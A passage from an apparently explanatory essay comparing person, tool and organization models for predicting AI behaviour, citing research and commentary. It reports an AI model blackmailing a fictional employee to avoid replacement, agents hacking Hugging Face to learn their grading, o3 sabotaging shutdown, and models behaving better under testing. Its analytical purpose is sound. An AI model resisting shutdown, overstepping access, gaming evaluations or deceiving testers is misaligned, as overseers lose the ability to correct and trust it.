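Marks and colleagues warn that evidence of this kind may be lopsided, because concepts that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to find and interpret than concepts it learned later. One study they cite found that fewer than 1% of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model. But such features often concern things like refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions, which matter a great deal to how an assistant behaves. A small share of new features could therefore still make the assistant quite different from any character in the training text.

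### Mistakes that people don't make

LLMs have made mistakes that no one would expect from a helpful, knowledgeable person. Models that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it does, answered no, then apologized and said yes.

Marks and colleagues compare the LLM to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known any better, but either way was trying to write a believable character. The mistake would count against the theory only if the number had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues think that most of the strange mistakes AI assistants make are like those of an author who couldn't do better. In the 3 + 5 = 8 example, they suggest that the LLM sees the Assistant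 both as knowing arithmetic and as saying no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because these are often tricks. Trying to portray both might produce an odd answer. So on their theory, the assistant has human-like intentions, but the LLM's abilities limit how well it carries them out.

This answer could excuse almost any failed prediction, because whenever the assistant doesn't act like a person, someone can say the LLM wrote the person badly. It is also not very convincing for the 9.11 mistake, since the models that made it could do much harder mathematics. To make it a real explanation, researchers would have to check separately what the LLM can do. They could, for example, have the model compare 9.11 and 9.9 while writing as a mathematics teacher or completing a textbook. If it gets the answer wrong only when it writes as the Assistant, lack of ability isn't the cause of the mistake.

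Faulty execution also doesn't explain strengths that people lack. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected to their calling AI assistants "astonishingly human-like". An LLM can write a whole file of code in one go without getting tired or bored, then start its next session with no memory except its notes, which no programmer does. The commenter bet that an LLM trained on the writings of an alien civilization would have more in common with our LLMs than our LLMs have with us. Marks and colleagues allow for new abilities, which they treat as things the Assistant has learned. But then the theory is much better at predicting what an assistant will try to do than what it can do.

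Another commenter argued that supporters of the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Training on insecure code can make a model malicious in other ways, but if it hadn't, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are just inexperienced. One of the authors replied that the code looked too egregious to be explained by inexperience, and that he would not have counted the opposite result as support. The commenter thought that surprising predictions would be much more valuable than explanations of known results.

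If the Assistant's possible characters come from pre-training, a base model should be able to recognize them. Amram (2026) tested this prediction in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram gave a post-trained model a hidden instruction that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, and Amram removed any answers that looked suspicious. The base model scored how probable each remaining answer would be from a secretly harmful assistant and from an ordinary one.

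With 30 answers at a time, these scores ranked the secretly harmful source above the ordinary one in 94% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When Amram showed the post-trained model both possible instructions and asked which had produced the answers, it did worse than guessing, at 36%. GPT-4.1 got 48%. A base model from a different family did nearly as well as the original one, which suggests the result isn't just a base model recognizing text from its close relative. This is good evidence that base models contain information about characters that the Assistant can't report when asked, but weaker evidence about post-training, because the harmful character came from an instruction and not from training.

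The theory is easier to refute with an assistant's intentions than with its mistakes, because a mistake can be explained as the model writing its character badly. That explanation would not work if an assistant skillfully and persistently pursued an aim that no character in its training text would have.

### Whether anything besides the character has aims

Such an aim would have to come from somewhere other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether this can happen. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, that the LLM has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off. At the other is the "operating system" view, that the LLM has no aims and runs the Assistant as a computer runs a simulation. Someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could still be badly surprised if the shoggoth view is right, but if the operating system view is right,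 only errors in the simulation could surprise them that way.

The "router" view falls between these. It holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to write. If developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the LLM could learn to write a character who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who can honestly say they don't know. In the second case, the user gets a false impression although no character has lied. This complicates the prediction about the system prompt, because a model that learned to switch characters would not have learned that the Assistant is a liar.

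Marks and colleagues also ran a test in which the user, not the Assistant, was speaking. They wrote a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would get a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message from the point where the user announces the result, it gave heads an 88% probability and tails 1%. The model also favored the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers across 50 versions of the test, half of them with heads and tails swapped, while its base model was usually close to 50%.

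So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not writing. On the shoggoth view, the LLM itself has acquired these preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. Both views explain the result, and Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle much.

They expect the character to account for most of an assistant's aims mainly because training tends to reuse what is already there. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs. But neural networks can learn to pursue goals without any characters to draw on, as chess and Go programs have through reinforcement learning alone. Longer post-training gives LLMs more opportunity to do the same.

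In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks human-like AI will not last. In his view, an AI can in practice achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled humans or by searching for whatever actions bring about a desired result. He thinks LLMs get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and since the humans they imitate mostly aren't ruthless, LLMs aren't either. He considers searching for results ruthless by default, because a rule against lying, for example, turns into a rule against getting caught.

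Byrnes argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so a superintelligence would have to rely on the second method, whether it is a modified LLM or something else. His weakest claim is that the second method would replace human-like motives. As a commenter on his post pointed out, humans also search for results, and their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. An LLM that had learned those instincts by imitation might keep them through further training. Byrnes expects them to fade as the system learns more from its own results.

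*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts much of the theory but reaches a similar conclusion. It compares pre-training to a market in which traders bet on what text comes next. Traders who bet badly lose their money, and post-training can only move money between those who still have some. This explains why a model easily becomes a helpful or a grumpy assistant, since both are common in human text. But that text contains no real superintelligence, so a superintelligent AI would have no well-tested character to take on.

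These arguments are stronger reasons to doubt that the person model will work for future AI systems than to avoid using it now. Marks and colleagues say the theory could become much less useful as post-training grows. They hadn't noticed it getting worse during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but this was only an impression. Researchers could test it by having the same people use the person model to forecast the behavior of successive AI models, and checking whether the forecasts become less accurate as post-training increases.

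## The case for treating AI as a tool

People who call AI "just a tool" may mean that it has no aims of its own, that people should stay responsible for what it does, or that its function and setting predict its effects better than its supposed psychology does. Writers often conflate these claims. Axios' *AI's colossal puppet show*, from December 2023, begins by saying that AI has only the goals people give it, then warns that talk of independent AI lets its makers shirk responsibility. But someone can accept any one of the claims and reject the others, and only the claim about prediction bears directly on which everyday model to use.

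### Aims and responsibility

Axios suggests picturing AI as a big puppet, because everything an AI program does starts with instructions and data from people, although it concedes that developers can't always trace the connection. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, gives a more exact reason for denying that AI has aims. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently can't do these things. The essay is a reply to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent and not a tool because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself.

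One objection is that nobody specifies an LLM's behavior line by line. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, points out that programmers used to give software both a goal and a method. To produce a payroll file, they specified the query, the validation rules and the output format. An AI agent often gets only the goal, such as "Resolve this ticket", and finds its own method, so it is not much like a puppet.

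*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against giving AI legal personhood, argues that people mistake unpredictability for autonomy. A random event can surprise everyone even though nobody intended it. The essay also cites the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby's remark that computers "are persons' artifacts". On this view, taking the intentional stance toward a chess program makes sense only because people designed it to win.

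That may be right about where the program's goal came from, but it doesn't help predict what the program will do next. Dennett's chess player predicts its moves best by assuming it wants to win, whoever gave it that goal. A system with no aims in Margaryan's sense could still act for hours as if it had some, and anyone predicting its behavior would have to take that into account.

Arguments about responsibility have even less to do with predicting what AI does. Margaryan compares three ways of framing AI: as a competitor that displaces people, as a collaborator that shares agency with them, and as a tool with a human "at the helm". Margaryan rejects "collaborator" because collaborators must have similar status, act intentionally and bear moral responsibility. Trent argues that the people who deployed an AI agent have to answer for its mistakes, because nobody can fire the agent or put it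 in front of a regulator.

This is a good reason to make the owner of the vending agent pay for its mistakes, but it doesn't help predict which mistakes the agent will make. The law often makes dog owners pay for bites, even though dogs have aims of their own. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley as saying that people can't treat something as both a tool and a colleague. She may be right about legal status, but an owner can accept full responsibility for the vending agent and still predict its behavior best by thinking of it as a shopkeeper.

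The same distinction matters for complaints about describing AI in human terms. In the *New York Times* essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, Weatherby (2026) criticizes researchers at Anthropic for comparing their models to Edmund in *King Lear*, who decides to become as base as people say he is. The researchers thought that models that learn to cheat at one thing come to see themselves as wrongdoers and behave badly more widely. Weatherby thinks such talk feeds a misguided panic about out-of-control AI. It may, but the comparison could still be a good way to predict what the models do.

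### The normal-technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the most developed argument for predicting AI from its function and setting. The two computer scientists call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect the world like other powerful technologies, such as electricity and the internet, and not like a new species. They view AI as a tool that people can and should control.

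Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns AI's effects on society. In a footnote to their essay, they set aside whether an individual user does better to think of a particular system as a tool or as something like an intern. Their argument is therefore highly relevant to how much harm to expect, but only indirectly relevant to whether the vending agent will give a customer a refund.

The case for treating AI as a tool starts with the delay between a new AI method and a change in how people live. Researchers invent the method, companies build products with it, people decide whether to use the products, and organizations rearrange their work around them, and each step takes time. Electric dynamos barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production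 lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

A more capable method doesn't remove these delays. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more conditions and collect more data. But this took over two decades because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same "capability-reliability gap" in AI agents. Even in booking travel or serving customers, mistakes are serious enough that an agent can't simply learn on the job.

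Their best example of why a model's psychology is a poor guide to harm is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The attacker might use AI to read employees' social media profiles, pick out targets and write each of them a persuasive message. None of these steps is malicious in itself. The model has no information about whether the message is for marketing or theft, so even a model with an excellent character might write it. Predicting the damage requires knowing about the attacker, and about the email filters and browser warnings that help protect the victim.

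Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving car companies. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively and did worse, and regulators revoked its license. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber sold it. The companies were making the same kind of machine, so the comparison is decent evidence that safety depends heavily on the deployer. It isn't evidence against the person model, because nobody tried to predict the cars' behavior by attributing personalities to them.

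AI's effects are hard to foresee even when we know the setting. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that the social effects of powerful technologies come from complex interactions with people and can seldom be predicted from the logic of the technology alone. By then, AI companions and "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had predicted had not happened. Someone who thought of a chatbot as a person might have expected sooner that people would befriend it. The normal-technology argument is more useful for predicting how fast AI will change society, and through whom, than what the changes will be.

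The case for treating AI as a tool doesn't depend on AI staying weak. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they think how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than how fast capabilities improve. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They allow that trials could get shorter, and ask whether computer simulations could do some of the testing and how regulators might work differently.

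Self-improving AI is the hardest case for this argument. The 2025 guide answers that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that became much better at chemistry would still have to wait for trial results. But this assumes that people will keep those limits even when a very capable system gives them reasons not to. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

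### What to expect from one system

For a single system such as the vending agent, the tool model gives more specific expectations. The agent should keep doing the same job in the same way. It won't get bored with the work or start wanting a bigger shop. If its prices suddenly change, the owner should look for an altered instruction, a new version of the model or a bad entry in its notes.

However, an owner has to know what a tool's function is to expect that function to be stable, and nobody fully knows this for an LLM. Even the developers who trained it can't list what it will do with every input. A defender of the tool model can reply that people often use tools that are opaque or unreliable. A photocopier that jams every morning is still a tool, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

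The reply is correct, but it bases predictions on a tool's past use rather than its design. Doctors learned what aspirin does from patients who had taken it. The owner of the vending agent likewise has to rely on the agent's record, which covers only the conditions in which people have already tried it.

Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will expect it to fail outside those conditions. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) explains why an LLM might fail there. A chess engine can't detect that a game is pointless, because its designers fixed the goal and it only encounters legal positions. Archer and Suhendra think LLMs have a wider range but a similar limit. They call LLMs "plot extenders", which continue whatever the context has started and can't step back to check whether the plan has become absurd.

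They apply this to two notorious incidents. In one, an Anthropic model in a test scenario blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. In the other, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Archer and Suhendra attribute both incidents to systems reaching the limits of their generality, not to rogue aims.

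But "failure" is a very broad prediction. A photocopier outside its range stops copying, whereas the OpenAI agents kept pursuing a goal and broke into another company's systems on the way, which calls for different preparation. Thinking of AI as a plot extender narrows the prediction, since forecasters can look at the story so far. But this is also close to Marks and colleagues' picture of an LLM writing a character, and to guess how the story continues, a forecaster has to ask what sort of character is in it.

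In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) uses the same incident to argue that the person model predicts better. Some agents let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves for the group. Some planned while others carried out the plans, and a few argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke says that people who think of the agents as broadly human-like can explain all of these behaviors at once, without needing a new theory for each, as people who see them as computer programs do.

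Goedecke has a point about the self-sacrifice, which few people who see AI as a tool would have expected. But humans sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse to, so calling AI "human-like" would have explained the opposite behavior just as easily. He also compares the person model with a weak rival, the view that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability. Someone who used the tool model but knew that training had rewarded agents for high scores might at least have expected them to look for the answers.

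*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) focuses on OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the company had not taken adequate precautions and that known methods of control would have prevented it. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. Here the claim about responsibility does affect prediction, because a company that has to pay for break-ins has more reason to prevent them.

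Kapoor and Narayanan also admit to some mistakes. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing its models. The last mistake is awkward for the normal-technology argument, which had located AI's risks in deployment, because these agents were still being evaluated. But the agents were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public learned of the problem while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan had expected dangerous behavior to appear early in this way.

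Anyone who treats AI as a tool should therefore expect harm to come mainly through developers, as well as users and deployers. That expectation is easier to defend for AI that only gives advice, called "tool AI" in a 2012 debate, than for the agents developers now build, which act without a person choosing each step.

### Tools that mislead

Axios writes, "AI doesn't tell lies. People use AI to tell lies." The alignment researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, takes nearly the opposite view in a podcast interview discussed in *Do we have to train AI as a creature*. He says people shouldn't think of AI as a tool, because "tools don't lie to you but creatures do". He adds that training a model to present itself as a tool with no internal states is training it to lie, and he calls GPT-5.2 extremely deceptive when it says it has no preferences.

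Marks and colleagues similarly predict that an LLM trained to deny having feelings may infer that the Assistant is hiding them. But what a model says under questioning is weak evidence, and denying preferences is a lie only if the model has them. The blog post's author, who runs workshops on digital wellbeing, disagrees with Davidad for a different reason. In the author's view, teachers can warn people that AI lies and flatters while still presenting it as a tool, and this helps people keep it from replacing their friends and family. That may be good advice on treating AI, but it doesn't help predict when an AI will lie.

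Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They note that leading models have already shown some deception and that developers test for it. Developers can also examine a network's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put safeguards around the model in case they miss it.

Tools can deceive people. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. The cars were tools, yet regulators who relied on the test underestimated their emissions. Volkswagen's engineers intended this, whereas an AI model might learn to behave better during tests without anyone intending it.

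For someone who treats AI as a tool, that would be worse than ordinary unreliability. Without a manual, they rely on the record of how the system has behaved, and that record is misleading if the system behaves differently when tested. They could try to look inside the network, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Otherwise they would have to ask what the system gains by passing the test and what it would do afterwards, which means taking the intentional stance toward it.

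## The case for treating AI as an organization

People who think of AI as a person or a tool assume there is one thing to predict, while those who think of it as an organization first ask what its parts are and how they affect one another. People who compare AI to an organization may be claiming that a single AI system resembles an organization inside, that many AI agents working together form one, or that the thing to watch is the company that made the AI. Each claim could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is quite different.

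### An organization inside one system

Some of the best-known comparisons treat corporations as a kind of AI. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that large corporations are intelligent artificial agents that we already live with. A corporation has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it in the minds and skills of its employees. When an employee makes a decision, others check it against the corporation's goals before the corporation acts. Kuipers thinks a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, as Apple showed in 1985 by firing its founder, Steve Jobs.

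The philosopher Christian List reaches a similar view in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), partly through Dennett's intentional stance. Economists routinely take this stance toward firms, and List thinks a profit-maximizing firm may fit the textbook picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. He also suggests that group agents are a special case of AI that runs on social rather than electronic hardware.

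None of this yet favors the organization model. If a firm is easiest to predict as one rational agent, a forecaster can ignore its departments, and could do the same with the parts of an AI system that resembled a firm. The organization model is worth the added complexity only if the parts make the whole do things that a single mind wouldn't.

List points out that in extreme cases a group can hold a view that none of its members shares. Suppose the vending agent has three components that each judge whether a new snack is popular, profitable and legal to sell. The owner's rule is to stock a snack only if it is all three.

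| | Popular? | Profitable? | Legal? | Stock it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Component B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Component C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority on each question | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the agent takes the majority answer to each question and then applies the rule, it will stock a snack that every component would have rejected, so the choice can't be traced to a component that would have made it.

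This example assumes that the system has separate components with their own judgments, and it isn't obvious that an LLM does. In *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, the writer Tom Slee (2023) thinks an LLM may be more like a corporation or an ant colony than an organism. Ant colonies farm and wage war, although no ant is in charge, not even the queen. Slee argues that there is also no single "I" behind an LLM's words. It can tell one person that it is a squirrel and another that it is a frog without detecting the contradiction. He thinks even saying that an LLM has biases implies that its attitudes are more constant than they are.

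Slee wrote in April 2023, before developers commonly gave agents notes to carry between sessions. His example also fits other theories. Marks and colleagues, who think of the LLM as an author, would expect it to write a squirrel for one reader and a frog for another.

Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, provide more direct evidence. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with that of ordinary assistants on 8,262 problems, using another LLM to look for signs of conversation. Even allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a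 sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judging LLM counted seven voices in its reasoning. One kept proposing bolder wording, and another objected when a proposal added an idea that wasn't in the original.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the conversation helps. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature that activates on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. Strengthening this feature raised the model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8% and made its reasoning more conversational. They also trained small base models with rewards only for correct answers in the right format, and the models' reasoning began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective.

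Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, conclude from this work that a "society of thought" is debating inside every reasoning model. That claim goes further than the experiments support. When Kim and colleagues weakened the surprise feature, all the signs of conversation became rarer, but accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%, so the model may not normally have relied much on internal debate for this puzzle. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its work more often, as one careful person would.

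The voices are also hard to count. Kim and colleagues tested their LLM judge on transcripts of human debates, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how many speakers the judge would count in the notes of one person arguing with herself. The researchers leave open whether a reasoning model simulates several people talking or one mind simulating that conversation. If it simulates one mind, the person model would predict its behavior just as well as the organization model.

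Some of the debate in a model's reasoning may also come too late to affect its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that words such as "wait" and "but", which usually suggest second thoughts, were common both before and after the point at which reasoning models settled on an answer. So a forecaster who reads a debate in the vending agent's reasoning can't assume that its decision is still open.

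### Many agents as one organization

The comparison is less speculative for a group of agents, because the parts are separate and send each other messages. But it is hard to decide where one agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030, in which a homeowner lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and works with a group of cheap Qwen agents, while Amazon's Alexa helps coordinate. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognizes the instance of Claude that approved the connection.

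It's hard to say how many AIs were involved. The eighteen Claudes began as the same model, but each had its own task and memory. A copy of an agent's weights alone may behave differently from a copy that also includes its instructions and the whole conversation so far. A long-running agent can also have its weights, instructions and notes replaced until nothing of the original remains.

Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, ask whom the law should penalize. In their example, whenever Betty misbehaves, everyone blames her identical twin, Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, punishing one of them won't deter either, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. So the right way to count agents depends on which of them share goals.

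A forecaster has the same problem, because whether an agent will resist being shut down may depend on whether it treats its copies as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, in which OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged attempts to shut it down. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when researchers told them that no other copy existed and they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But the new wording also made the situation more like a story about an AI facing death, and models that had learned from such stories could have been responding to that similarity.

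The best argument for the organization model is that people have long dealt with agents that are hard to count. Kuipers pointed out that corporations can split, merge and own one another in ways that have no equivalent for individual humans, and that people can set up dummy corporations to hide who is responsible. A corporation can also outlive everyone who works for it. In these respects, a swarm of AI agents is much more like a corporation than like an individual person.

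People also predict what organizations will do from the roles in them. Evans and colleagues give the example of a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Likewise, if one agent in the vending business sets prices, the owner can replace the model in that role and expect the new one to set prices too. The owner may be able to predict more from the roles than from each model's character, provided that the agents stick to their roles.

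Arbel and colleagues want to turn the comparison into law with the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and sign contracts, and each of its official acts would need a digital certificate. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might waste the company's money and computing power. A-corps that chose badly would run out of both. The survivors would behave like single agents with coherent goals and take care to avoid fines. The prediction is clear, but nobody has set up an A-corp to test it. Human firms face similar pressures, yet many survive for decades with departments that work against each other.

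### The company behind the AI

An AI system can also be the product of an organization without being one. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether people who treat a computer socially are responding to the humans behind it. In their first study, everyone had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some participants that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which shouldn't have happened if people always have the programmers in mind. A second study, with a "networker" in place of the programmers, had a similar result. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself.

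These studies long predate LLMs, but they fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that people hardly ever compare AI to an organization. People may still be wrong to ignore the company. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model many users had grown attached to. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) recounts that OpenAI temporarily restored the model after widespread complaints and tried to make the new one, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier". Users who thought of GPT-4o as a friend had no reason to expect its sudden withdrawal, or a change in its successor's personality because strangers had complained. Thinking of it as a tool might have led them to expect the withdrawal, since companies often discontinue products, but to predict OpenAI's response to the complaints, it helped to know that the company didn't want to lose customers.

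The same goes for advertising. According to a timeline in *ChatGPT US Online Discourse Initial Deep Dive*, OpenAI tested ads on ChatGPT's free and Go tiers and then began a wider pilot between August 2025 and May 2026. Someone might have predicted the ads from the company's costs, but not from the assistant's character.

Knowing what a company wants is less helpful for predicting what its AI will say. Arbel and colleagues mention a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that it reinforced some users' paranoid and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted the rewards in training, including feedback from users. The company presumably wanted satisfied customers but hadn't intended this behavior.

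List gives a more general reason for caution: a corporation can't act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system can operate with little or no human input once it is running. People make up a corporation but only shape an AI. He compares AI designers to parents, who greatly influence an adult child but don't decide what the child does.

### How AI differs from a company

Slee calls corporations "already a superintelligence", and others have used the comparison to argue that a superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than a large company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such an AI could destroy humanity, rejects the comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He grants that companies are far better than individuals at work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft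 had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov once beat a team made up of the rest of the world at chess. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than airliner design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

He also argues that companies don't pursue their goals as single-mindedly as an AI might. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prison, and few employees would do anything to keep their company alive. A superintelligent AI could think much faster than people, run one enormous mind instead of many small ones that have to talk to each other, and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. However, Arbel and colleagues' twins cast doubt on the last point. Two copies with separate tasks may each aim to be the one that succeeds,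 which would make them more like colleagues than parts of one mind.

The Go example has a mathematical side. Suppose a group solves a problem by having each member suggest an idea and choosing the best one. The group can't do better than its best member's idea, so the question is how quickly that idea improves as the group grows. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average quality of the best of n independent ideas is

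μ + σ · e(n)

where e(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the vending agent's marketing ideas bring in $1,000 a week on average, with a standard deviation of $200:

| Independent ideas | e(n) | Best idea, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | $1,308 |
| 100 | 2.51 | $1,502 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $1,648 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | $1,770 |

Going from 10 ideas to 1,000 takes a hundred times as much work and brings in only $340 more a week.

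Even this is optimistic if the ideas are alike. When the quality of any two ideas has a correlation of ρ, the gain shrinks to σ · e(n) · √(1 − ρ). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If the same figures held for the quality of ideas, the best of 1,000 AI ideas would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, hardly better than the best of 10 independent ones. The best idea from 1,000 people, with a correlation of 0.2, would be 2.9 standard deviations above average. This is only an illustration, because forecast errors and the quality of ideas are different things.

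Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. In one set of tests, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

A group also has to recognize its best idea. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. But a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Human groups have this problem too. Strong players would probably have voted against the AlphaGo move that looked irrational to Lee Sedol.

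So a large team of AI agents may be less impressive than its size suggests. But AI agents avoid some of the limits on human groups. A company can do more work at once by hiring, but it can't react faster than the people making the decision. Agents can work in parallel and each think faster than a person. A company also has to find and train every new employee, whereas an owner can copy an agent that already knows the job, so even a small gain from the thousandth idea may be worth its cost.

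The calculation also assumes that nobody improves on anyone else's idea. If ten agents each suggest a variation on the previous round's winner, the group can gain a little in every round and soon reach a better idea than any member would have had alone. Human teams do this too, but agents can get through many more rounds in a day. They still need a reliable way to tell which variation is best, which is much easier for a program that can be tested than for a five-year business strategy.

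### Predictions that set the organization model apart

If a single AI system is like an organization inside, the vending agent should sometimes act against a conclusion it has just reached. For example, it might conclude in its reasoning that a refund breaks the owner's rules, then send the customer a message granting the refund. The person model would suggest a change of heart or dishonesty, and the tool model would suggest a fault. The organization model predicts that such conflicts will follow a pattern, depending on which processes produced the reasoning and the message. Researchers would have to identify those processes beforehand, though, or they could use the model to explain any contradiction after the fact.

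If a team of agents works like an organization, many of its failures will come from poor coordination between members. Each agent may do its own job well while the team sells a snack below cost, because the agent that negotiates with suppliers never told the one that sets prices about an increase. Tests of each agent alone would miss this, so experiments on AI organizations have to test the whole team. A second and third reviewer will probably catch far fewer of the errors the first one missed than they would in a human team if all three are copies of one model, because copies tend to miss the same errors. A forecaster who relies on the analogy with a human organization has to correct for this difference.

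Someone who watches the company behind an AI can make predictions about when the AI's behavior will change. If vending agents in different cities, with different owners and histories, all run on the same company's model, their manner should change in the same week when the company releases an update. The change should tend to follow what the company has been hearing from customers, investors and regulators. A forecaster could test this by writing down the expected date and direction of the next change, then checking whether agents built on a rival's model stayed the same.

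## Predicting what AI can and cannot do

People judge what others can do partly by how hard a task seems. If a new shop assistant can't count the cans on a shelf, a manager is unlikely to trust them with the monthly accounts. Human projection applies the same reasoning to AI, assuming that whatever predicts human performance also predicts an AI's. (People can also project preferences, by assuming an AI wants what they would want.) The person model encourages projecting human abilities onto AI, but this predicts well only if the tasks people find hard are also hard for AI.

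### Forecasts of ChatGPT's math results

For *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) collected 414 multiple-choice math problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty for people as the share of online participants who got it wrong, with about 40 answers per problem. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5.

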